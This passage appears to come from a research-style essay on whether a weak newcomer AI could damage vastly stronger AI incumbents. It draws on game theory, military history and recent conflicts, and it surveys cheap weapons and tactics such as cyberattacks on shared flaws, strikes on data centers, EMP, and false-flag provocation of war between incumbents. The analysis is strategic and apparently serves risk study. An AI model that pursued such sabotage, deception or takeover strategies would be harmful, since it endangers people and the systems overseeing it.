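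A weaker side can try to increase the number of battlefields. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) let both sides add battlefields before dividing their armies. When the gap in resources is wide enough, only the weaker side adds them, because each one stretches the larger army further. A newcomer AI would add a battlefield by finding a kind of attack that the incumbents had not prepared for at all.

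The secrecy in the Blotto game also matters. In *Managing asymmetric conflict*, Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues (2006) studied an incumbent, such as a government, that faces weaker challengers. Challengers can win by moving second, after the incumbent has committed to defenses against a different kind of attack. A newcomer would have this advantage if it could study the incumbents' defenses before choosing its weapon. But if the incumbents could see inside the warehouse, they would be the ones moving second. That seems more likely, since they are much better at watching.

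### When both sides spend more

The contest formula depends only on the ratio of attack to defense, so doubling both doesn't change the result. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether this holds in real conflicts. The question matters here because technical progress would strengthen both the newcomer and the incumbents.

One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Say a system contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to be left with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. In a system with ten flaws and two equally capable searchers, that comes to:

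- 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one
- 2.5 if each finds five
- 0.9 if each finds nine
- none if each finds all ten

When the attacker and defender both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two rarely find the same ones, but the defender benefits later because few flaws remain that it hasn't found.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and attackers lose two troops for every defender they meet. If each side has two units, the defender must spread its troops across all ten crossings, with 0.2 units at each. The attacker fills two crossings, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at each crossing, which is enough to destroy a full unit of attackers, so nobody gets through.

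Their models mostly compare sides of similar strength, but the zero-day formula also works for unequal ones. If the incumbents search *R* times as hard as the newcomer, the newcomer does best when the incumbents have found half of the flaws, and it can then expect *N*/(4*R*) usable ones. With 10,000 flaws and a resource ratio of 1,000, that is 2.5 flaws, which might be plenty. With a ratio of a million, it is 0.0025. As in the Blotto game, the newcomer needs the number of weak points to be at least about as large as the resource ratio.

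Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for growth to favor attack first and defense later. First, an attack on a fully covered point must fail. Second, the defender must eventually be able to afford to cover every point fully. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker must be likely to find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole must do real damage if it gets through at even one point, and fail if it gets through at none.

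Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and the defender fires three at every incoming missile, 0.8 percent of the missiles get through. That is about one in a salvo of 100 and about 80 in a salvo of 10,000, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker. Firing more interceptors at each missile would let fewer through, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. If only five could usefully engage each missile, about three out of 10,000 would still get through, however rich the defender was. A newcomer would still have to build the 10,000 missiles, but this crowding could help it more than any improvement in its own weapons, because it stops the incumbents from turning extra wealth into extra safety.

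The zero-day model rests on assumptions that may not suit AI. It covers a single round of conflict in which nobody adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that software keeps changing, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. The defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than it creates them. The model also treats flaws as interchangeable, but some famous attacks needed several at once, so an attacker that has found only one or two is at a disadvantage.

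Assuming that the two sides search independently probably overstates the newcomer's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Much more capable incumbents would presumably find the easy flaws first, and those are the ones a weaker newcomer is most likely to find. The incumbents might then already know about almost every flaw the newcomer discovers, and the newcomer would run out of usable flaws long before the incumbents had found them all.

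### The numbers nobody has

The resource ratio is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, but it is a poor guide to the danger by itself, because the danger depends on how much of their resources the incumbents devote to defense. Suppose the warehouse runs on a megawatt and, very crudely, that effort is proportional to energy. If the incumbents used a trillionth of the Earth's present energy supply for policing, they would have 20 watts, and the warehouse could put in 50,000 times as much effort as they could.

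If incumbents used all the Sun's output, a trillionth of it would be about 380 million times the warehouse's power. Dividing that trillionth among 1,000 vital points would leave the newcomer a chance per attempt of about one in 380,000 if *m* is 1, and about one in 600 if *m* is 0.5. Shared protection would lower these chances to about one in 380 million and one in 20,000, respectively. These estimates assume a watt is equally useful to both sides, which favors the newcomer, because the incumbents would use theirs far more cleverly.

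The number of vital points is also unknown, but the incumbents would strongly influence it. They could build spares so that no single loss was severe, or they could depend on a few enormous facilities because that was more efficient. They would also influence how many attempts the newcomer got by deciding how closely to watch it and how harshly to respond to a failed attack.

They would have much less control over *m*, which depends on the technology. In principle, people could measure it by testing the same attack against stronger and stronger defenses. If a tenfold increase in defense cut the attacker's success rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, *m* would be about 1. If the rate fell only to 0.8 percent, *m* would be about 0.1. But a value measured with defenders ten times as strong as their attackers might not hold when defenders are a million times as strong.

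## How have weaker human powers fared against stronger ones?

Around 2000, American strategists debated whether China would become a "peer competitor", a country that could match the United States militarily. Christensen (2001), in *Posing Problems without Catching Up*, did not expect this to happen for decades. But he argued that China could still endanger American interests, above all in Taiwan, if it could hurt the forces that the United States sent there.

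Geography would help China, because Taiwan is about 100 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland and very far from the United States, whose forces also have commitments elsewhere. China could fire missiles at American bases in Japan, hack military networks, blind satellites with lasers or lay mines outside Taiwan's harbors. Mines are an old technology, but they are hard to find, and the American fleet in the region had only two ships for clearing them. A Chinese military textbook that Christensen studied described an enemy's sophistication as a weakness, because a military that relies on computers has more to lose when they fail.

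These plans might well have failed. American naval experts told Christensen that submarines would struggle to lay mines safely near harbors, and that vessels sent back to add more could hit the first batch. He still saw a danger if leaders in Beijing believed the plans would work. They might attack if they felt cornered over Taiwan, or if they expected casualties to drive the Americans home. They might also attack if they thought that another war had tied the Americans down, or that they could split the United States from allies such as Japan. One Chinese analyst suggested that a tenth of the enemy's strength would be enough to hold off an intervention fairly effectively.

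Weaker powers have sometimes attacked much stronger ones. By one estimate, Japan had less than a tenth of the war potential of the United States in 1937. Its leaders seem to have understood by 1941 that a long war was hopeless, but they still attacked Pearl Harbor. China was even weaker when it attacked American troops in Korea in 1950. Christensen pointed out that weakness can encourage an early attack, since a side that would lose a long fight has reason to strike hard at the start. Modest aims also make an attack more tempting. Beijing wanted Taiwan to accept an abstract "one China" and showed no desire to run the island, so a limited campaign might have looked sufficient.

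In an exchange titled *Power and Resolve in U.S. China Policy* (Gries and Christensen, 2001), the political scientist Peter Hays Gries objected that nobody can infer a country's intentions from its weapons alone. He argued that pride, anger and the behavior of other countries also affect what leaders do. He also criticized an article for contradicting itself, since it began by doubting that American strength would deter China and ended by recommending more of it. Gries warned that Beijing might mistake a display of resolve for aggression and respond with the attack Washington wanted to prevent.

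Christensen, who replied in the same exchange, had already partly agreed with Gries in his original article. There he urged Washington to assure Beijing that the United States would not support Taiwan's legal independence. He also warned that military superiority, however great, might not deter China if Beijing thought Taiwan was leaving for good. So both agreed that a stronger side cannot count on its strength to prevent an attack.

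Distance would not help a newcomer AI the way it helped China, because the incumbents would already be running nearby infrastructure, such as power stations. If there were several incumbents, though, the newcomer might benefit if they were distracted or mistrusted one another.

### How often the weak win

Japan lost its war, and China's ended in a stalemate. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examines how such contests usually end, using wars from 1800 to 1998 in the Correlates of War, a standard dataset. It measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result because strong countries have commitments elsewhere. It counts a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still leads by at least five to one. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and it won more often as time went on.

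That figure makes the weak look more successful than they were. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong. Multiplying population by troops also makes the gaps look wider than they are. A country with a little over three times as many people and troops as its opponent would reach the five-to-one threshold. He put the American advantage in Vietnam at 53 to 1, but the United States had only about ten times as many people and ten times as many troops as North Vietnam.

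Arreguín-Toft attributed these outcomes to strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they ambush a patrol and disappear, or as a strong attacker does when it terrorizes civilians. The strong won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weak won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thought this delay defeated the strong, because their leaders had promised a quick victory and had to keep explaining why it hadn't come.

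The coding may have slightly favored his theory. A bombing campaign could count as indirect if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. Some campaigns may therefore have been put in the category for which his theory predicts failure because they were already failing.

Andrew Mack's older theory held that weak sides win because they care more. Their survival is at stake and the strong side's is not, so the strong side eventually loses patience. Arreguín-Toft replied that this cannot explain why weak sides have become more successful over time against opponents with a similar advantage. Both theories are mostly about the strong side giving up. American forces won nearly all the pitched battles in Vietnam, and no American city or factory came under attack. The United States left because the war had lasted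 too long and cost too much for what it might achieve.

The attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans in one morning and left the American public determined to fight until Japan surrendered. Hurting a strong opponent is different from wearing out its will to fight, and can make that harder. An AI incumbent might have no voters to tire of a war. It could still give way over something it cared little about, but the 30 percent figure is poor evidence that a weak side can do crippling damage.

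### Sixty warheads

North Korea's position rests much more directly on the damage it could do. It has possibly assembled around 60 nuclear warheads and has material for at least 30 more, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Sixty is about half of one percent of all nuclear warheads. In August 2026, South Korea's defense minister gave a range of 80 to 120, a day after President Trump had said 57, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026).

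Which figure is right hardly matters for deterrence, since a few warheads could kill millions of people in Seoul or Tokyo. The uncertainty probably helps North Korea, because an attacker that doesn't know how many weapons there are can't be sure of destroying them all.

American forces attacked over 13,000 targets in Iran in six weeks of 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. Iran is not among the nine countries that SIPRI lists as having nuclear weapons. The contrast with North Korea suggests that a small nuclear arsenal can make a country much safer, but North Korea also had other protection. In 1994, before it had tested any nuclear weapon, the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear complex but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea also has China as an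 ally.

A nuclear arsenal also doesn't deter every attack. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, even though both countries have nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, and nuclear weapons may have limited the conflict.

### Drones against expensive defenses

Few weak powers have nuclear weapons, but almost any of them can get drones. Published estimates of the price of a Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, mostly run from $20,000 to $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly 80 to 200 times as much as the Shahed it is fired at. Firing may still be right, since the drone could be heading for something worth far more than the interceptor.

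In late 2023, the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. They never controlled the shipping route, but they sank several ships and made it so dangerous that many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. They also claimed to have hit American warships, including the aircraft carrier *Eisenhower*, but the US Navy denied it. Bilmes (2025) estimated that American military operations in Yemen, Iran and the wider region cost between $9.65 billion and $12.07 billion in the two years to September 2025, though the Red Sea accounted for only part of that.

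In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with small drones that it had to launch from nearby. Its agents smuggled 117 of them into Russia, hid them in trucks and launched them near several air bases. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion in damage. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Even the lower count was a remarkable return on drones that probably cost a few thousand dollars each at most. Russia no longer builds some of the bombers it lost, but it kept bombing Ukraine after the raid.

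The American war with Iran that began in February 2026 tested a much richer defender. By American count, its forces intercepted more than 1,700 ballistic missiles and attack drones. They used about 1,000 Patriot interceptors and hundreds of others, according to estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that the whole war cost about $40 billion, including damage to bases, so some attacks evidently got through. *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar total from the Congressional Budget Office.

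$40 billion is a little over a tenth of one percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy. The interceptors were harder to replace than the money. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* found only 76 deliveries of the SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor for ballistic missiles, in budget documents. Ships that run out must return to port because they cannot reload at sea. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reported that by July the Pentagon was also warning about its stocks of interceptors for Patriot and THAAD, two missile-defense systems. A defender can be hundreds of times richer than its attacker and still run short of a weapon it urgently needs. AI incumbents with automated factories would presumably restock much faster.

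Defenders also adapt. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, August 2026) describes a race in the United States and India to build $5,000 drone interceptors, which would cost between a tenth and a quarter as much as a Shahed. If they work well, the price advantage would shift to the defender, at least against slow drones. They would not stop a ballistic missile, and a defender would need many of them in many places.

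### Wrecking a peace

A weak party can also do harm by ruining something that needs widespread cooperation. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) studies this in civil wars and defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. In Angola, for example, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost the 1992 election that was meant to settle the civil war and went back to fighting. Although he couldn't dictate the terms of peace, he was able to prevent it, and hundreds of thousands of people died.

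But spoilers often fail. The Khmer Rouge boycotted Cambodia's 1993 election and threatened to disrupt it, but about 90 percent of registered voters turned out. Stedman concluded that whether spoilers succeed depends crucially on what outsiders do as custodians of the peace. *Peace building and spoilers* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) adds that badly designed or imposed peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling.

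Savimbi is a doubtful model for the newcomer because he had an army and held much of Angola. So are the Hutu extremists who destroyed Rwanda's peace agreement in 1994, because they controlled much of the state. A better example of a very weak spoiler is Yigal Amir, the law student who shot the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Historians still disagree about whether the peace process would have succeeded if Rabin had lived.

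A peace agreement is unusually easy to spoil because it depends on former enemies continuing to choose not to fight. Incumbents building a power plant in orbit, by contrast, would not need the newcomer's consent. But if they depended on a fragile agreement among themselves, a newcomer that could make one of them suspect another might do a lot of harm with very little force.

### Threats that the strong side stopped

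Strong countries have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons program before it could produce a weapon. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria never rebuilt, but Iraq turned to a larger secret program to enrich uranium, which Israel could not bomb because it didn't know where the sites were. Foreign governments largely missed the program until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

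In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Trump said that the American strikes had obliterated them. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the United States was at war with Iran again. Preventive strikes can delay a weaker side's program, but the value of the delay depends on how the stronger side uses the time.

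Defenses have also withstood large attacks. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said that it and its allies had intercepted 99 percent of them. Several ballistic missiles hit an air base but did little damage. Israel and its partners had days of warning, and most of the drones took hours to arrive. A surprise attack would have met a less prepared defense.

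Some strong powers have won by taking away the weak side's hiding places. Arreguín-Toft describes how the Russian empire fought Muslim tribes in the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859. Fighters attacked Russian columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrillas need both a sanctuary and a population that will support them. Incumbents that could watch every warehouse would deny a newcomer AI a sanctuary.

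### How far the comparison stretches

The gaps in these cases are tiny compared with those people imagine for AI. The widest is probably between the United States and North Korea, whose economies differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. If a newcomer AI ran on a megawatt, incumbents using only Earth's present energy supply would have about 20 million times as much power, and incumbents using all the Sun's output would have nearly 4 × 10²⁰ times as much.

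When the two sides have differed more sharply in technology, the weaker one has often done very badly. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 of its own soldiers. Both armies had brave and intelligent commanders, and the technological gap between them was far smaller than the gap between a warehouse of old chips and an AI that runs the planet.

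Equal intelligence may be the most important thing human rivals share. Ukraine could plan its raid undetected for over a year because its planners were at least as clever as the Russians whose job was to catch them. North Vietnamese commanders studied their defeats and changed how they fought. A newcomer AI would have to surprise incumbents that could work out its possible next moves better than it could.

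Human societies are also vulnerable in ways that an AI might not be. North Korea's warheads deter because they threaten people who cannot live anywhere else. They would do much less to deter an incumbent AI that had backups and did not care about people.

Law, public opinion and low stakes often hold a strong country back, and this restraint has saved many weak fighters, too. But a weak side that counts on it can be wrong. In 1900, after the British had captured a Boer capital in southern Africa, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in their choice of guerrilla war. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, and the Boers lost. Nobody knows whether similar restraints would hold back an AI incumbent.

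Most of these differences suggest that history overstates the newcomer's chances, but the difference in available weapons could mean that it understates them. The Houthis and the Ukrainians were limited to early twenty-first-century explosives, whereas a newcomer could use whatever people and AI systems had invented since. North Korea has a thousandth of America's wealth, but it can still threaten American allies because nuclear weapons, invented in 1945, are destructive enough to make much of that difference irrelevant.

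## Which cheap weapons could damage an AI incumbent?

A weapon threatens an incumbent only if it can harm something the incumbent needs or values. An engineered pathogen, the usual example of cheap mass destruction, kills people but doesn't damage machines. If a plague emptied a city, a data center on its outskirts would keep running until it lost power or something broke.

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. The last column covers the engineers in the warehouse and everyone they know.

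| Weapon | What it mainly hits | Main cost | Needs advanced AI? | Danger to the newcomer's builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | People | Expertise | Perhaps not | Very high |
| Mirror life | Most living things | Years of difficult research | Perhaps | Very high |
| Cyberattack | Software and whatever it controls | Expertise and computing | Yes, against a capable defender | Low, unless the power fails |
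| Drones and sabotage | Power, cooling, factories | Thousands to millions of dollars | No | Fairly low |
| Nuclear weapons | Cities, power grids, some electronics | Nuclear material and missiles | No | High |
| Self-replicating machines | Anything they can use as material | Unknown | Almost certainly | High |
| Orbital debris | Satellites | A rocket | No | Low |
| Vacuum decay | Everything | Unknown, and it may be impossible | Almost certainly | Total |

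Nothing here is known to be cheap, available today and able to reach every copy of a well-established AI.

### Weapons that kill people

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, described his team's search for ways an AI could cause human extinction. They judged a pandemic plausible, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Producing that much gas would be expensive, and the warming would harm machines much less, since they would need more cooling but don't depend on crops.

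Mirror life would kill more widely. These hypothetical organisms would have molecules that are mirror images of those in natural ones. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a LessWrong post, Felix Choussat warns that such bacteria could kill most humans and wipe out most plants and insects. Nobody has made any, and in 2024 a group of scientists recommended in *Science* against trying to make them.

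Choussat suggests that a government without better weapons might develop mirror life as a last-resort deterrent. He also lists a misaligned AI among those who might release it, because the AI would be immune. For the same reason, a newcomer could not use mirror life to deter an incumbent AI that is indifferent to humans. If the incumbent already had a slight reason to remove humans, releasing mirror life would help it.

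### Incumbents that still need workers

Disease could hurt an early incumbent indirectly, because the AI might still depend on people. AI Impacts argues that this dependence gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone prematurely, but it also gives somebody else a way to hurt the AI. People run and repair power stations. AI Impacts puts the working life of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, at about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is known only to engineers who learned it on the job, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

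A pandemic could therefore cause power failures within days or weeks, as crews fell ill, and a chip shortage some years later. The incumbent could delay the shortage by storing half of its chips. If stored chips barely aged, the full set would last ten to fourteen years instead of five to seven.

The incumbent might learn to do the work itself. AI Impacts argues that it would need to test its skills first, because even a robot with hands as good as a person's still has to learn each trade, and that humans would probably notice an AI practicing chipmaking. One reader objected that this argument overlooks obvious partial remedies because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. An incumbent that already held most of the world's power would also have little reason to hide its practice factories. Its dependence on people might then end as soon as its robots were good enough, perhaps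 well before the newcomer existed.

The newcomer would have the same weakness for longer. Its warehouse also needs electricity and engineers, and it probably has fewer spare parts, so a plague that crippled the incumbent could easily destroy the newcomer first.

### Hacking the machines

A cyberattack could damage the incumbent directly without killing anyone. It mainly requires expertise, which a newcomer AI might supply for itself. Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real attacks.

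Choussat is unsure whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage when AI systems fight over computer security. He is more confident that attackers will do well against old, badly maintained systems that a lot depends on. An incumbent that had recently taken over human infrastructure would inherit many such systems.

In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Crews restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. An incumbent that still employed such crews could recover the same way, but the blackout might last much longer if it had dismissed them before its robots could do their work.

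The most serious possibility is a common flaw, a weakness shared by many copies or systems that lets a single attack work on all of them. A million identical copies of an AI would probably respond in much the same way to the same malicious input, and restoring a backup would restore the flaw too. The newcomer might not have to find every copy, since the incumbent's own network could carry the attack to most of them. But the incumbent could study its own software far more closely than the newcomer could, and it could give some copies different designs. Tests of current AI offer some evidence about how often weaker attackers find flaws that stronger defenders have missed.

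### Power, data centers and chips

Attacking a data center doesn't require advanced AI. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region had outages. Nearly two months later, Amazon expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

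These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains why the buildings are easy targets. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground. Cooling units and generators are exposed, and an attacker who destroys enough of them can shut down a site without hitting any servers. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Nobody has publicly established whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

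Iran did months of damage with cheap drones, but it disabled only three sites in one region. An AI with copies on other continents would have lost some capacity and kept running. A newcomer would need to strike many more sites, or find a few that all the others depended on.

The 2026 war also tested whether chip production has such a point. It disrupted gas production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* reported that no company could make advanced processors without it. But ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, recycles 80 to 90 percent of its helium, so a given reserve lasts five to ten times as long. It also had large stocks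 and several suppliers.

The helium shortage was a side effect of the war, but a newcomer could look for the input with the fewest substitutes. Oxford Economics did not expect severe disruption either, but warned in *Chip sector has enough helium for now* that one missing input could halt a whole production line. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Even so, an attack on chip production would mainly stop the incumbent from growing, because its existing chips would keep working for years.

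In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a problem much like the newcomer's. He asked what the United States could do, quickly and alone, against a hostile AI that had spread around the world and could survive without human maintainers. He left out physical strikes on power and computing because he thought they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale. Shutting down the internet looked hardly more feasible, because more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables connect its networks, and a capable AI might get around any gaps through private links and satellites.

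Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. If the United States would struggle to defeat a widely distributed AI, a newcomer running on a warehouse of old chips would presumably struggle more. But he was looking for a way to contain or eradicate the AI everywhere, and a newcomer that only wanted to cause serious losses could aim for much less.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosion destroys machines as well as people. Vermeer's team doubted that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would cause human extinction, because people are so widely dispersed. Data centers are far more concentrated, so the same arsenal could probably destroy most of the large ones.

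The newcomer would first have to get a warhead. Choussat points out that AI could provide the expertise to build a nuclear weapon, but that enriching uranium and manufacturing on a large scale would still take physical resources. Incumbents that ran most of the world's factories and power stations would have a good chance of noticing an enrichment plant. Stealing a weapon would be quicker, if any human government still had one.

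A warhead that explodes high above the ground can also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, an area about the size of Iceland. At that rate, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, and North Korea's 60 or so warheads could cover 4 percent of it if the country had suitable missiles for all of them.

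The pulse might not destroy the computers it reached. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and many data centers are built roughly like that. Power lines are more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy. Vermeer thought it would be practically impossible to know how a pulse would affect electronics without setting one off. The newcomer would also cut off power to the people around it, and it would need to shield its own old chips.

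### Replicators, debris and the vacuum

A self-replicating machine would build copies of itself from materials around it. Nobody has built one that can do this from raw materials, but it could be a very cheap weapon, because the newcomer would pay almost nothing for the machines after the first. If the incumbents have a million times as many machines and the newcomer's double in number every week, the newcomer could equal the incumbents' present stock in about 20 weeks, since a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings.

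That calculation assumes that nobody interferes for 20 weeks and that the incumbents don't expand in the meantime. If the incumbents' machines doubled as quickly, the newcomer would stay behind by a factor of a million. It would need a design that doubled faster than theirs, or a place to grow where they weren't looking. If the newcomer lost control of its machines, they might use its builders as raw material too.

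Computer worms already replicate themselves. One option Vermeer considered was "digital vermin", programs that would spread through computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needed. He called the idea speculative and warned that people might lose control of the vermin. Losing control might not matter to a newcomer that only wanted to do damage.

Orbital debris could damage an incumbent that depended on satellites. In 1978, the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais showed how collisions between satellites could produce fragments that cause further collisions. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces in orbit. Only a few countries have shot down a satellite, and a newcomer would need a rocket and somewhere to launch it unseen.

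A chain of collisions could make some orbits too dangerous to use, although this would probably take years or decades. Incumbents could still leave Earth, because a departing spacecraft crosses the crowded region quickly and is unlikely to hit anything. Air resistance clears the lowest orbits within a few years, but fragments much higher up can stay for centuries. So debris might deprive an incumbent of its satellites and delay it, with little direct harm to people on the ground.

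According to some physical theories, empty space could collapse into a more stable state. This collapse, called vacuum decay, would spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Distance would offer very little protection, so unlike everything else in the table, vacuum decay could reach an incumbent spread over many stars. It would also kill the newcomer and everybody on Earth.

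Nobody knows whether an AI could trigger it. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies far above those of any particle accelerator, apparently without setting it off. This suggests that an accident is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a device designed to trigger it. If such a device were possible, the incumbents would probably learn of it long before the newcomer did.

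Choussat mentions other speculative weapons, including antimatter bombs about 300 times as powerful as fusion bombs of the same mass. He also describes a neutrino beam that, with a large enough industrial lead, could disable an enemy's warheads from the other side of the planet. Only the incumbents would have that lead, so exotic physics could just as easily widen the gap between them and a newcomer.

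### As the incumbents grow

The weapons that could damage an incumbent would change as it replaced human infrastructure and workers. At first it would rely on old power grids and human engineers, so a newcomer could hurt it with drones, disease or ordinary hacking. Once robots ran its industry, disease would no longer affect the incumbent unless it cared about the victims.

An incumbent might become more fragile before it became safer. Suppose it built the first chip factory that could run without people and then let the human chip industry decline. Until it built a second factory, one fire could set it back for years. A newcomer that appeared before the second factory was running would have a much better target than one that appeared a decade later.

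Most of these weapons could not reach assets off the planet. A drone or an electromagnetic pulse on Earth would not damage a factory on Mars. Malicious software could still reach the factory by radio, but the factory could block messages from Earth and run on its own.

An incumbent that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost no energy if it lost Earth, as Yudkowsky's figure for daylight implies. To do serious damage by then, the newcomer would need either a weapon that spread by itself, such as one that exploited a flaw still present throughout the incumbent's systems, or a target on Earth that the incumbent valued for reasons other than energy.

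### Harm without a direct hit

A spoiler action could do damage long after the incumbents' own machines were out of reach.

If there were several incumbents, the newcomer might provoke a war between them. Vermeer noted that an American attempt to stop a rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses could look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and other countries might respond in kind. A newcomer could try to create such a misunderstanding on purpose. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics' computer systems in South Korea and left false clues that pointed to North Korea. Security researchers exposed the forgery about a month later, and the United States eventually charged Russian officers.

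Incumbents could probably investigate much faster than that, and they would all know that a third party might be trying to turn them against one another. The trick is more likely to work if they have to respond within seconds, or if one of them already wants an excuse to attack.

The newcomer could also ruin a resource that the incumbents share, such as orbits or undersea cables. According to Kahn, the seventeen cables that run through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Kallenborn and Willis (2025), in *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, study facilities whose loss would have consequences around the world. They note that the risks differ between countries that merely depend on such a facility and those that have it on their territory. Incumbents might neglect a shared resource for a similar reason, if each one that helped protect it got only part of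 the benefit. Kallenborn told Fortune that he had spoken to senior officials around the world and that "basically no one" was considering these risks systematically.

The third target is whatever the incumbents value for its own sake. An incumbent that wanted humans to flourish would suffer a terrible loss in a pandemic even if all its machines survived. It could back up its software, but not people or ecosystems. Known, cheap weapons could therefore threaten a benevolent incumbent at any stage of its growth, as long as the people it cared about remained within reach.

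The warehouse's builders probably wouldn't want this, since they and their families could be among the victims. But they might lose control of the newcomer, and a few people might accept the risk, as some terrorists and doomsday cults have done. An incumbent with stranger values might treasure something else that it couldn't replace, but the newcomer would have to work out what it was.

### Will destruction get cheaper?

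Choussat argues that AI will make mass destruction cheaper because AI systems will help design cheap, lethal weapons and will themselves keep falling in price. The effect should be greatest for weapons that depend more on knowledge than on materials. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. At one point it grew anthrax from a harmless vaccine strain.

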